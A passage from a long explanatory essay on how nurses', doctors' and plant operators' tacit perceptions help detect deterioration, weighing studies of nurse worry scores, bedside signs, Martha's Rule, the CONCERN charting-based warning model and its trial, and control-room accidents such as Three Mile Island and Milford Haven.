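Transfer to intensive care is a more objective outcome than a reviewer's opinion. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a transfer within the next 24 hours, and a score of 4 alone had a ratio of 40.4. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly reports 40.4 as the ratio for scores of 3 or 4.) Both ratios are very high, and higher than that of the blood sugar test for diabetes described earlier.

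Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the ordinary risk of a transfer to intensive care at 0.15% per patient per day, or odds of about 1 to 666. Multiplying those odds by 17.8 for patients with a score of 3 or 4 gives about 1 to 37, so about one in 38 of them (2.6%) would go to intensive care within a day. For patients with a score of 4, the risk was 5.8%, or about one in 17.

The study recorded 76 transfers over 31,159 shifts of about eight hours, which suggests a higher starting risk of roughly 0.7% per patient per day. The paper does not explain the difference. From that starting point, a ratio of 17.8 would raise the risk to nearly 12%, so almost nine in ten of these patients would still not go to intensive care within a day.

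Nurses' serious worries were therefore right 77% of the time when judged by whether the patient needed a doctor, and 2.6%, or perhaps 12%, of the time when judged by whether the patient needed intensive care. The figures differ because many patients who need a doctor never need intensive care. Reviewers confirmed 380 deteriorations but only 76 patients were transferred, so staff must have dealt with most of the problems on the ward. The 77% is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to ask for a visit, and the lower figure to a manager planning intensive care beds.

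The AUROC for a transfer within 24 hours was 0.96 with all five levels of the score and 0.92 with the levels grouped into three. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that this is higher than for most published early warning scores, but they did not calculate an early warning score for the same patients. In the DENWIS study, which included that comparison, the vital signs performed slightly better.

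The Mayo study also does not show that worry came before the vital signs changed. Its 24-hour window opened as soon as the nurse recorded the score, so a worry noted ten minutes before a transfer counted as much as one noted 20 hours before. Nurses also knew the patient's vital signs when they gave their scores. The researchers accept that they could not separate intuition from conscious analysis of the facts.

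### When a worry changes the outcome

The chance of a rapid response call within 24 hours was 16% after a score of 2 or more, 37% after a score of 3 or more, and 63% after a score of 4. Because a worried nurse can make the call, these figures partly measure how often nurses acted on their own worry, much as the typhoid doctor's hunches came true because of what the doctor did next. A transfer to intensive care is better evidence because other clinicians have to agree to it, though a nurse's insistence may still influence them.

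Acting on a worry can also make it look wrong. If early treatment keeps some patients out of intensive care, the worries that prompted it count as false alarms. Researchers who only observe normal care can't tell these patients from those who were never in danger.

In the Mayo study, nurses who raised a score during a shift contacted a provider, usually a physician assistant, nurse practitioner or junior doctor, in 93% of cases for a score of 2 and 98% for a score of 4. Providers came to the bedside in 29% of cases for a score of 2, 38% for a 3 and 43% for a 4, though some who did not come may have ordered tests or treatment by phone. Even when nurses were most worried, providers did not come to see the patient in more than half of cases, and many of these nurses had probably become worried by looking at the patient.

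### Eight signs that need no equipment

A recent study tested bedside signs against the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs with the patient's mental state and need for oxygen. NEWS is the most widely validated score of its kind, but some urgent conditions barely affect it. For example, a patient having a heart attack may score below 5, a common threshold for urgent review.

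In *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026) reviewed records from 2013 to 2018 for 4,581 patients at a 450-bed hospital in California. Staff had already called a rapid response team for each patient, and 224 of the patients (4.9%) died within 24 hours of the team's arrival. The team's nurse had noted what each patient looked and felt like on arrival, before starting any treatment.

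Eight observations were linked to death within the day:

- yellow skin (jaundice)
- receiving extra oxygen
- slow capillary refill, meaning that a fingertip takes more than three seconds to regain its colour after someone presses it
- altered mental state
- laboured breathing
- a body that feels cold in all or part
- ashen, blue or mottled skin
- dry skin

Together they had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.704 for NEWS. A shorter list of slow refill, cold skin, laboured breathing and altered mental state scored 0.751. Two of the 520 patients with none of those four signs died within the day, compared with 116 of the 857 with at least two of them.

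The comparison favours the eight signs in several ways. The researchers chose and weighted the signs using the same patients they tested them on, while NEWS already had fixed weights. They acknowledge that their model may fit this hospital too closely. About 93% of the patients already had a NEWS of 5 or more. NEWS is mainly useful for picking out such patients from a whole ward, but the researchers used it to rank people who were nearly all very ill. Extra oxygen and mental state are also part of NEWS, so the two methods overlap.

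Jaundice had the strongest link with death, but it can indicate long-standing liver disease as well as a sudden collapse, so a sign that predicts death does not necessarily mean that a patient has just deteriorated. Sebat and colleagues excluded 29% of the calls because of missing data, and the patients in those calls were somewhat more likely to die. The results are good evidence that looking at and touching very sick patients adds useful information. They can't show that these signs appear before the vital signs change, because someone had already called for help.

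All eight signs are easy to teach, according to the researchers. A sign that staff can list and teach is no longer tacit knowledge, but it may still be missing from the data. The Californian nurses recorded skin colour only because their form had a free-text field for a description, which the researchers had to search for words such as "mottled". Many of the things nurses notice, then, go unrecorded because the form has no box for them.

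A few signs may be harder to write down. Douw's list includes "a look in the eyes", but a trainee who reads that will not know which look to worry about.

### Doctors' gut feelings about children

Family doctors face a similar problem with less information. They see many children with coughs and fevers, usually briefly, and very few of these children have a dangerous infection. In 2012, Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues published a BMJ study of 3,890 children and young people who had visited a doctor in Flanders. The doctors recorded their clinical assessment and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why.

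On clinical assessment, 3,369 of the children did not seem seriously ill, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners, reported that acting on gut feeling would have caught two of the six but also caused 44 false alarms.

Gut feeling therefore had a sensitivity of 33% and raised false alarms for 1.3% of the 3,363 children who were not seriously ill, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 25. The doctors had this feeling about 46 children in the group, and two of them, or about one in 23, were seriously ill. The 44 false alarms seem acceptable, since a missed case of meningitis can kill a child and a second examination takes a few minutes.

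But the ratio depends on six children. If the doctors had felt uneasy about one of the sick children rather than two, the ratio would have been about half as large. Shen noted in a review for an American magazine for hospital doctors that only 21 children in the whole study went into hospital.

HealthDay's *Doctors' Intuition May Be Key to Spotting Infections in Kids* reported that less experienced doctors in the study had gut feelings more often, and that senior doctors' feelings were no better at identifying sick children. At the Mayo Clinic, by contrast, nurses with more than a year's experience were right more often.

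One plausible reason is that ward nurses get more practice. They see patients deteriorate fairly regularly and find out what happened to them. Van den Bruel told the University of Oxford that vaccination has made serious infections in children increasingly rare, so doctors have less experience of them than they used to. If intuition develops as Kahneman and Klein describe, these doctors would have had few chances to learn. But the study included so few sick children that it could easily have missed a real difference between junior and senior doctors.

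A doctor's gut feeling can also be part of a formal rule. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe one for ruling out serious infection in children that checks four things: the doctor's gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged between 1 and 2.5. If any of them is present, the child needs a closer look. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and wrongly flags 13% of children without a serious infection. In a group like the Flemish one, it would catch about 20 of the 21 children with a serious infection and flag about 500 others. Because gut feeling is on the checklist, doctors don't forget to count a perception that no thermometer could supply.

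### Who can call for help

How much a nurse's worry helps a patient depends on what the hospital lets staff do about it. Douw and colleagues describe three arrangements. In some hospitals, worry alone is enough to call the rapid response team, so a nurse can call about a patient whose vital signs are all normal. In others, worry only adds to a combined score, so the vital signs must also have started to worsen before the team will come. Some hospitals don't count worry at all, which makes it harder for a nurse without objective evidence to get help. Under the second and third arrangements, worry isn't enough to call the team while the vital signs are still normal, which is when the warning would come earliest.

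Nurses often hold back from calling the rapid response team when they are worried, although the usual objection to relying on worry, raised in *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry*, is that it could lead to unnecessary calls and overuse of the teams. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites a review at one hospital in which worry prompted nearly 25% of rapid response calls. It also cites a study in which many nurses did not call the team even though they were worried and knew that the patient met the criteria. At another hospital, having a nurse practitioner lead the team instead of a doctor made nurses less afraid to speak up, and the team saw more patients before they became seriously ill.

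Patients and relatives have even less power to get help than nurses. Martha Mills, a 13-year-old British girl, died of sepsis after hospital staff did not act on her family's concerns. Her death led the National Health Service in England to introduce Martha's Rule, which lets patients, families and staff demand an urgent review from a different team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. Staff must also ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Families may notice things that nurses can't, since they know how the patient normally looks and behaves. Parents' concern also strongly influenced the gut feelings of the Flemish doctors.

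NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026, of which 72% came from families and carers. Hospitals classed 4,336 calls (32%) as being about acute deterioration. The share was 60% for calls from staff, 29% for those from families and 20% for those from patients. Of the deterioration calls, 574 led to a transfer (for example, to intensive care or a specialist ward), 1,930 led to some other change in treatment, and 1,832 ended with advice only. Many of the other 9,145 calls raised a real problem, such as a late test or a medication mistake.

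From June 2025, hospitals also reported whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered a review anyway. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls, and in 1,816 of these (81%) it was too low to trigger a review. About two-thirds of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

In 1,248 cases over ten months, a Martha's Rule call led doctors to change the care of a patient whose early warning score would not have prompted a review. The 81% figure is not the share of deteriorating patients that the scores miss, because the calls disproportionately concern patients with low scores. People use Martha's Rule when they think nobody is responding, and staff will usually have responded already to a patient with a high score. The figures also leave out patients who deteriorated without anyone calling, and there is no comparison group to show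 what would have happened without the review. NHS England advises against using the figures to compare methods of escalation.

Few calls have come in so far. Hospitals received 1,180 in March 2026, an average of five or six per reporting site, while the country has about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month. NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) announced a fuller national evaluation, which will examine patients' outcomes and the staff and resources the scheme needs.

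According to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026), Martha's Rule will extend to every hospital accident and emergency department in England, including the waiting rooms, by March 2028. This will test the scheme differently, because staff there are often meeting the patient for the first time, and a relative may be the only person present who can tell that something has changed.

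## Can a computer read a nurse's worry from the charts?

A patient whose lungs are failing can have normal oxygen readings for hours if the nurse keeps turning up the oxygen supply. But the pattern of charting changes, because an uneasy nurse tends to check the patient more often, sometimes at odd hours, and to type a comment beside the reading so that the doctors notice how much extra oxygen the patient needs.

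The CONCERN warning system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) looks for such patterns. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. Hospitals require a minimum amount of charting, so a nurse who does more has probably seen something that seemed important.

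Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, a summary of the team's research, describes two early studies that supported this. One covered 15,000 ward patients and 145 who had a cardiac arrest. Over 48 hours, nurses recorded 6 to 10 more vital signs and about one more optional comment for patients who died than for those who survived. The other looked at 201 cardiac arrest patients and found that optional comments tended to accompany abnormal measurements. Nurses who chart more are therefore often reacting to a measurement that anyone could see, rather than to a worry that isn't reflected in the measurements.

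### From charting to a coloured icon

The 2021 version of the model tracked 15 nursing actions: recording or commenting on each of five vital signs, taking all five together or only one, giving an as-needed drug, withholding a scheduled one, and writing a note. The model counted each action separately at common and uncommon times, which made 30 measures. Four more gave the date and time, and another 21 recorded topics in the nursing notes, such as chest pain or "general concern".

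The model doesn't use the charted values themselves, so a heart rate of 60 counts the same as one of 160, but the notes give it some information about the patient's condition.

Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives two examples of charting that raises the score. In one, a nurse checks vital signs every two hours on a unit that requires a check every six. In the other, a nurse withholds a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a patient's heart rate, usually about 90, is now around 60. A rate of 60 is normal for most people and is worrying here only because it is below this patient's baseline.

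A later version turns these measures into a risk estimate with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a nurse took more than a certain number of readings overnight. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in turn, fits each one to the earlier trees' errors, and adds up their results. The researchers developed the model on 217,166 past hospital stays. It uses 24 hours of charting to predict whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Deterioration means death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, a transfer to intensive care or a rapid response call.

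As with the Mayo Clinic's worry score, predicting a rapid response call partly means predicting what a worried nurse will do, so predicting death is a better test.

The system recalculates the risk every hour and shows it, without a pop-up, as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. Double-clicking the icon opens a page with the factors behind the score and its trend over up to 72 hours. In *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) planned for 2% to 3% of patients to be red and 20% to 25% yellow. On a ward of 30 patients, that is six or seven yellow icons and usually no more than one red.

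Nurses may learn little from the icon, since they are usually already worried. It is mainly for the rest of the team, because doctors seldom read the comments nurses leave in the chart.

### The trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the icon in 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in two American health systems. They randomly chose 37 units to show the icon, while the other 37 carried on as usual. Each health system took part for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025.

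Because the trial was randomised, a patient saved by early treatment would count as one fewer death in the units with the icon, rather than making a correct warning look like a false alarm.

The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. Patients died in 181 of the 33,024 stays with the icon (0.55%) and 265 of the 27,869 without it (0.95%). NEJM Journal Watch puts this at one death avoided for every 250 patients. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.644, so at any point during a stay, a patient's risk of dying was 35.6% lower with the icon. The 95% confidence interval was 0.532 to 0.778, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

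The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, but the published protocol had not listed sepsis as an outcome. Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not differ clearly between the groups.

The trial also reported that stays were 11.2% shorter, which doesn't match its own figures. The adjusted ratio for length of stay was 0.914, a reduction of 8.6%. The average stays, 157.9 hours with the icon and 172.7 without, also differ by 8.6%. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 randomised trials, reports that a later correction changed the ratio to 0.96. That would make stays about 4% shorter, or roughly seven hours less for a week-long stay. Columbia University still gives 11.2%. The review still describes a lower risk of death in the trial.

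### Why more transfers may be a good sign

Patients in units with the icon were 24.9% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. A transfer is also a treatment, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that patients were harmed. Suppose patients on two wards develop the same infection. The first ward's team notices early and moves its patient to intensive care, where the patient recovers. The second ward's team notices too late and its patient dies on the ward, so the first ward has one more transfer and one fewer death.

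Yin and colleagues warn against treating every transfer as a bad outcome. Liu, a reviewer for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to add intensive care capacity before adopting such a system.

The transfers also complicate the count of deaths. In each group, the deaths, cardiac arrests, cases of sepsis, transfers and live discharges add up to the number of stays, so each stay appears only under whichever of these outcomes came first. A patient who moved to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer, not as one of the 181 or 265 deaths. If the icon had only led staff to transfer dying patients sooner, deaths would have seemed to fall.

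A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the units with the icon would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra patients had died in intensive care, more than half of the reduction would remain. The counting method also leaves out deaths after sepsis, and sepsis was more common under usual care, so the method could hide some of the benefit. A simple count of all deaths in hospital would be more convincing.

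Columbia University describes a follow-up analysis of 1,013 hospital stays with unplanned transfers. Patients from wards with the icon died less often than those from other wards. Earlier treatment could explain this, but so could a lower threshold for transfer, since including less sick patients lowers the death rate among transferred patients even if nobody benefits.

### Where the 42-hour lead comes from

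The team often says that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other warning scores. That figure comes from the 2021 analysis of past records, but Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents a lead of nearly two days as a finding of the trial.

In that analysis, Rossetti and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio of a red icon at different times before an event. They did the same for high scores on NEWS and on the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which also uses vital signs. A red icon 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high MEWS or NEWS 6 hours before one, a difference of 42 hours.

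This does not mean that the icon turned red 42 hours before the other scores rose in the same patient, or that doctors gained 42 hours to act. A patient who was gravely ill for days could have had a red icon throughout. But the analysis does suggest that charting contains information that vital signs lack. In a model that included all three scores, a red icon multiplied the risk of an event by 6.69, a high MEWS by 1.74 and a high NEWS by 1.59.

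### What else could explain the result?

Many patients moved between units during their stay, so the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If a patient moved from a ward with the icon to one without it and died there a day later, the researchers counted it as a death under usual care. Doctors who worked in both kinds of unit could also have carried habits from one to the other, which would make the icon look less useful than it was.

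The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units to the icon group's 9, and its patients had slightly more long-term illness. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the hazard ratio for death, which was 0.636 before adjustment. But it moved the ratio for sepsis from 0.823 to 0.925, removing more than half of the apparent benefit.

The pandemic delayed the trial at one health system by a year, and hospitals were short of staff throughout. Both groups worked under these conditions, so the pandemic does not easily explain the difference between them. But an icon that marks the patients who need attention may help more when staff are overstretched than in a normal year.

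The researchers originally planned to follow units over time, but they say they switched to randomising them before the trial began, which strengthened the design. They dropped a planned comparison of whole units because patients moved so much. They had also expected to update the model every three months, in case nurses charted differently once their charting controlled an icon, but after an interim check they kept the same version throughout.

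It is unclear whether the nurses' signal or the shared display made the difference, because units with the icon got a new model, a prominent display and staff training together, while the others got none of these. A third group with the same icon and training, but a score based only on vital signs, would have helped to separate the effects.

Other trials suggest that showing staff a warning is often not enough. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013) tested alerts that identified high-risk patients well. Of the patients with an alert, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of the rest. But telling a nurse about the alert did not reduce deaths or transfers. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* also found no significant effect on deaths when wards replaced paper charts with a digital system.

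Perhaps CONCERN worked because it gave doctors information that nurses already had, whereas the 2013 alert went to nurses, who may already have known what it reported. The trials took place in different hospitals with different staff, so they support this explanation only weakly.

### Results from other hospitals

In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 63,285 intensive care admissions at 208 American hospitals. They tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead.

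| Information used | AUROC | Share of deteriorating patients caught | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs (MEWS) | 0.67 | 24% | 12% |
| How often nurses charted | 0.67 | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 0.71 | 28% | 26% |

How often nurses charted predicted deterioration about as well as what they charted, and the two together did better than either alone. This supports the idea behind CONCERN, but the combined model missed nearly three-quarters of the patients who deteriorated. CONCERN's developers reported an average AUROC of about 0.95 for their model, though on a different task. The test by Wan and colleagues had no clock times, so it could not pick out checks at unusual hours. It also compared patients about to deteriorate with patients about to leave intensive care or the hospital, which probably made the two groups easier to tell apart. Two of CONCERN's creators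 co-wrote the study, so it was not fully independent.

In *Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes in patients with acute myocardial*, adding charting measures to a model for heart attack patients raised its AUROC by a similar amount, from 0.71 to 0.76. The paper describes this gain as too small to guide treatment without further testing.

No second randomised trial has yet confirmed the fall in deaths. Yin and colleagues found no clear effect on deaths from predictive warning systems, and rated the evidence as very uncertain. They left CONCERN out of their main analysis because its trial mixed ordinary wards with intensive care. A one-third reduction in deaths would be remarkable for an icon, and the most surprising results often shrink when someone repeats the study. The CONCERN team's next study covers five health systems but is observational, so it will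 not settle whether the system reduces deaths.

### The model needs someone who reacts

CONCERN detects that someone at the bedside responded to signs it cannot detect itself, such as mottled skin or a look in a patient's eyes. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that a frightened relative, a care assistant or a doctor can set off the extra checks, as well as the nurse. She adds that charting habits vary between units and between nurses, and that nurses on a hectic shift may enter their readings late. The signal could therefore arrive late just when patients are sickest.

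Messages between staff leave a similar trace. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* examined pager messages about hospital patients. Patients deteriorated during 5,114 of the hospital stays. In 645 of these cases (12.6%), nobody had sent a page about the patient in the previous 24 hours, so a model that relied on new pages would have had no data to use.

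Automation could also weaken the signal. If a device automatically records a reading every five minutes, the number of readings no longer shows that anyone was worried. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to add more comments instead, and they plan to adapt the model as charting changes. But someone still has to write those comments, and if nobody has looked closely at a patient, the charting may be as sparse as it is for a patient who is doing well. The icon may then be green for both.

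## What do plant operators notice that control room displays leave out?

CONCERN works only while someone is at the bedside to react. In many industrial plants, operators moved away from the equipment decades ago and now monitor it on screens in a separate room. Shoshana Zuboff, an American social psychologist, studied this move in pulp mills in the 1980s and described it in the book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Workers who had judged pulp by touch, smell and sound had to learn to run the same process from numbers.

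### What the mill workers lost and gained

Zuboff wrote of "felt knowledge", which builds up in the hands, nose and ears as a person works. *Memories of a Dying Industry* (Krebs, 2017) describes this knowledge at Frogmore Mill in southern England, where a paper machine from about 1895 ran until 2009. In 2013 Krebs watched two paper-makers run a small machine built in 1902. They walked up and down it constantly, reaching between the hot drying cylinders to feel how moist the paper was, because paper that gets too dry turns brittle. Before the mill had control instruments, almost everyone who passed the reel at the end of the machine ran a hand over it, feeling for the slight snag that meant a thin spot was forming.

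The paper-makers also listened to the vacuum boxes, which suck water out of the wet pulp and get louder when the pulp holds more water, because the vacuum has to work harder. Steve Fuller, one of the paper-makers, said that workers hardly notice the constant drone but go to investigate any small change in it. Krebs borrows a distinction between listening for whether something is wrong and listening for what is wrong. The caretaker in the boiler room could hear at once that something was wrong but needed a minute to work out what it was.

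Some of this knowledge was written down. A handbook from 1952 already told paper-makers to listen to the howl and hum of the vacuum boxes, and explained that an overworked box makes cloudy-looking paper. A new worker could learn that from the handbook, but would still have to learn what their own machine normally sounded like.

Zuboff also saw benefits in the move to screens. Computers automate work, but they also "informate" it, Zuboff's word for recording data about the work that people can learn from. A worker with a hand on the reel feels the moisture at one spot at one moment and can't compare it with last Tuesday's. Stored readings allow that comparison, if workers learn to reason about a process they no longer touch. The Los Angeles Times' *In the Age of the Smart Machine by Shoshana Zuboff*, a review from the time, objected that Zuboff undervalued implicit, personal knowledge. It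 also reported that Zuboff expected managers to use the new data at first mainly to scrutinise their workers.

This evidence comes from watching people and talking to them. Zuboff spent five years on the research, which also covered offices, and built her theory from the fieldwork. In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones found that later researchers often cited Zuboff's book but used its theory only piecemeal. He redrew the theory as diagrams precise enough for others to test.

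Like the interviews with neonatal nurses, this fieldwork shows which cues people rely on but not how often they are right. The paper-makers in Krebs's account may also remember their skills as better than they were, because those skills were a large part of their professional identity and their industry was dying.

### Telling a real change from constant change

Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, ranks three industries by how much of the process operators can see. Nuclear power stations rank lowest, followed by refineries and then steelworks, where some control rooms have a window over the molten metal. Monitoring a reactor in normal running involves more than watching steady dials until one of them moves.

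Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, studied operators at two nuclear plants and found that the readings changed all the time and nearly all of the changes meant nothing. Unlike the caretaker, who had a steady hum to compare with, the operators had to pick out the few changes that mattered and follow them up, and this was the difficult part.

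The two plants were in Canada. One had an older control room built almost entirely from analog instruments, and the other was slightly more computerised. Operators at both had worked out similar ways to cope, which Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, sorts into three kinds. They removed changes that meant nothing, made important information stand out, and created information the designers had never planned to provide. The researchers call this "finishing the design" and conclude that monitoring is more like solving a problem than keeping a lookout. Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, then examined how control room technology affects the work.

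In a hypothetical example, an operator is filling a tank, which will take three hours. The operator temporarily lowers the tank's high-level alarm to the halfway mark, as a reminder to check the valve, and does other work until it sounds. The designers meant that alarm to signal a fault, and the log will record it as one. A program trained on the log would learn something false about the tank, because the log doesn't include the operator's reason for lowering the limit.

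In the Brazilian study *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008) recorded some real cases. They followed five crews at a large nuclear plant for a total of about 24 hours, with video cameras in the control room and recorders in the operators' pockets. They chose periods when the crews were starting the reactor up or shutting it down, because operators are busiest then.

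In one case, the crew began testing instruments just after the reactor shut down, and alarms went off continually. The alarm system could not distinguish a running plant from one that was shut down, so it flagged normal shutdown conditions as faults. The tests also kept stopping important equipment, and the reactor operator complained that the crew could not tell whether a stoppage came from the test or from a real problem. The crew eventually silenced the buzzer by going into the cabinet behind it, which was against the rules.

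Carvalho and colleagues think the crew's decision to silence the buzzer was reasonable, because the reactor was off and the noise was making their work harder. But it also meant the buzzer would not have sounded for a real fault. If the alarm system had suppressed only the alarms engineers expect during a shutdown, the crew would have had less reason to silence the rest.

Another case shows that experience also helps people decide that an odd reading is harmless. During a start-up, with the reactor at 12.5% power, a reading began to swing, so the operator stopped raising the power. An instrument technician recognised the pattern over the phone. The flow of water feeding the steam generators was very low, and at such low flows small variations can produce false signals. The crew could increase the flow only by raising the power again. They decided to try raising it by 5%, although no written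 procedure allowed for that, and it worked.

The technician explained away a worrying reading, much as the nurse in the neonatal unit did with the test strips. Carvalho and colleagues accept that breaking a procedure improves control only if the operator's understanding of the plant is accurate. They describe departures from procedure that turned out well, but 24 hours is too short to show how often such decisions go badly.

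### Walking the plant

According to Kluge, visitors to a control room first notice how quiet it is. The door shuts out the plant's sound, heat and smells. Most plants therefore also have field operators, who work outside among the equipment. A typical refinery shift has two to five field operators for each console operator.

Field operators can feel a bearing running hot or a pipe that has started to vibrate, smell a leak, or see a puddle. Kluge describes them as human sensors who check whether the instruments are reading correctly. They are also the first to reach a disturbance, where they can confirm or contradict what the console operator sees on the screen. Console operators sometimes walk through the unit themselves to keep up their "process feel".

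In one of the Brazilian cases, a field operator on such a walk saw that an auxiliary tank was leaking and phoned the control room. The reactor was starting up, at about 33% power, and at first nobody knew where the water was going. If the tank's level had fallen far enough, the reactor would have shut down automatically. The control room had no alarm for the tank, and the only display of its level was a paper chart recorder on a side panel, far from the main desk. After the call, the crew sent someone to read it.

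The plant had been measuring the tank level, and a chart showed it falling, but someone had to walk over to the chart to see it. The problem was how the level was displayed. An alarm on the tank would have been a cheap fix, but it would have sounded only once the level dropped to a set limit. Someone who sees water on the floor can give a warning before then and say what is leaking.

Calling the control room took some effort. Field operators at this plant could not carry radios or pagers, because the signals might interfere with the instruments. The control room called them over loudspeakers, which did not reach every part of the site, and they had to walk to the nearest phone to respond. An operator who finds a leak will make that walk, but one who only thinks a pump sounds odd may mention it later or not at all.

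Plants can also let the equipment operators need to check a display fall into disrepair. The tower that overfilled at Texas City had a sight glass, a small window that lets a person standing outside see the liquid level. The US Chemical Safety Board found that dark residue had made it unreadable and that it had been out of use for years. A clean sight glass might have shown the crew that the display's reading of 7.9 feet was wrong.

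None of this evidence shows how useful it is for operators to walk the plant. To measure that, a plant would have to record what field operators suspected on every round, as the Mayo Clinic did with nurses' worry.

### When the crew has the wrong picture

Operators can also be badly wrong, and two well-known accidents are evidence against relying on their sense of the plant.

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only whether the control system had signaled the valve to close. When the light went out, the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed. Pipes beyond the valve were unusually hot, but the crew put this down to a small leak they already knew about. A gauge seemed to show that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency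 supply. Part of the reactor core melted.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inquiry ordered a study of the control room and the crew's performance. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues published it in 1980 as *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*. Carvalho and colleagues write that display and procedure design played a major role in the accident, and that regulators around the world responded by asking for control rooms that took more account of how people work.

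The pipe carrying hot water away from the valve stayed hot, which contradicted the light, because the pipe should have cooled if the valve was closed. But the crew drew on their experience to find a harmless explanation for the heat, a risk that Klein and colleagues describe in experts.

In the 10.7 minutes before the 1994 explosion at Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, or about one every 2.3 seconds, according to Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. Nobody can read, understand and act on alarms at that speed. The explosion slightly injured 26 people and cost about £48 million in reparations, not counting lost production. The British safety regulator named poor display design and poor alarm ranking among the main causes.

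A single fault can produce a flood like this because the parts of a plant affect one another. Adhitya and colleagues simulated a refinery tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. A pump returns cool liquid to the top of the tower, and in one scenario it weakens:

- The top of the tower warms up, which sets off the first alarm.
- The liquid that the pump should be moving backs up in its drum and sets off a second.
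- The heat spreads down the tower and sets off four more.
- Less vapour condenses, so the level at the bottom falls too low.
- The remaining vapour builds up until the pressure is too high.

The simulated tower had eight alarms, and one weak pump eventually set off all of them. Kluge notes that a severe failure in a nuclear plant could change the state of 500 warning lights in the first minute and more than 800 within two.

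Adhitya and colleagues tested whether more time helps people diagnose faults. Some participants had a display that predicted alarms shortly before they went off, while others had only the ordinary alarms. All of them had to work out which of six faults had occurred. Participants who saw the predictions reached a diagnosis sooner but were no more likely to be correct. This was a laboratory simulation with a short list of possible answers, so it is weak evidence of how experienced crews would do. Still, it suggests that a system can give operators an early warning without helping them understand the fault.

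The experiment also included two faults that nobody could have told apart using the screen. Loss of cooling water and condenser fouling, a buildup of dirt on the condenser's surfaces, set off the same alarms in the same order. The simulated plant had no sensor for cooling water flow, so the researchers accepted either answer as correct. At a real plant, a field operator standing beside the condenser might have been able to tell which fault had occurred.

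The two accidents are therefore evidence against the judgement of people in control rooms more than against the senses of people beside the machines. The crews at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven were working mainly from instruments, including one that misled them and many alarms that went off at once. But being close to the equipment might not have prevented the accidents, since the crew at Three Mile Island knew of a real physical sign, the heat in the pipes, and misread it.

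### What sensors can replace

Some of the old cues now have good substitutes. An instrument can measure the moisture in paper continuously, so operators don't have to put a hand between hot cylinders. The louder vacuum at Frogmore meant the equipment was working harder, which a meter could also show.

A plant can sometimes get new information from sensors it already has. Nuclear Engineering International's *Listening in real time* describes how engineers investigated a series of unexplained alarms at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, while regulators let it keep running. To check whether parts inside the reactor were vibrating too much, the engineers used neutron detectors outside the core, because small movements inside it change their signal. They found that the vibration was normal. They then compared the neutron signals with readings from other sensors, including thermometers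 where water leaves the core. The comparison pointed to irregular water flow, which came from fuel assemblies of a new design.

No field operator could have walked into the core to find that out. The alarms showed only that something was wrong, and people had to work out why by proposing causes, testing them and discarding the ones that failed.

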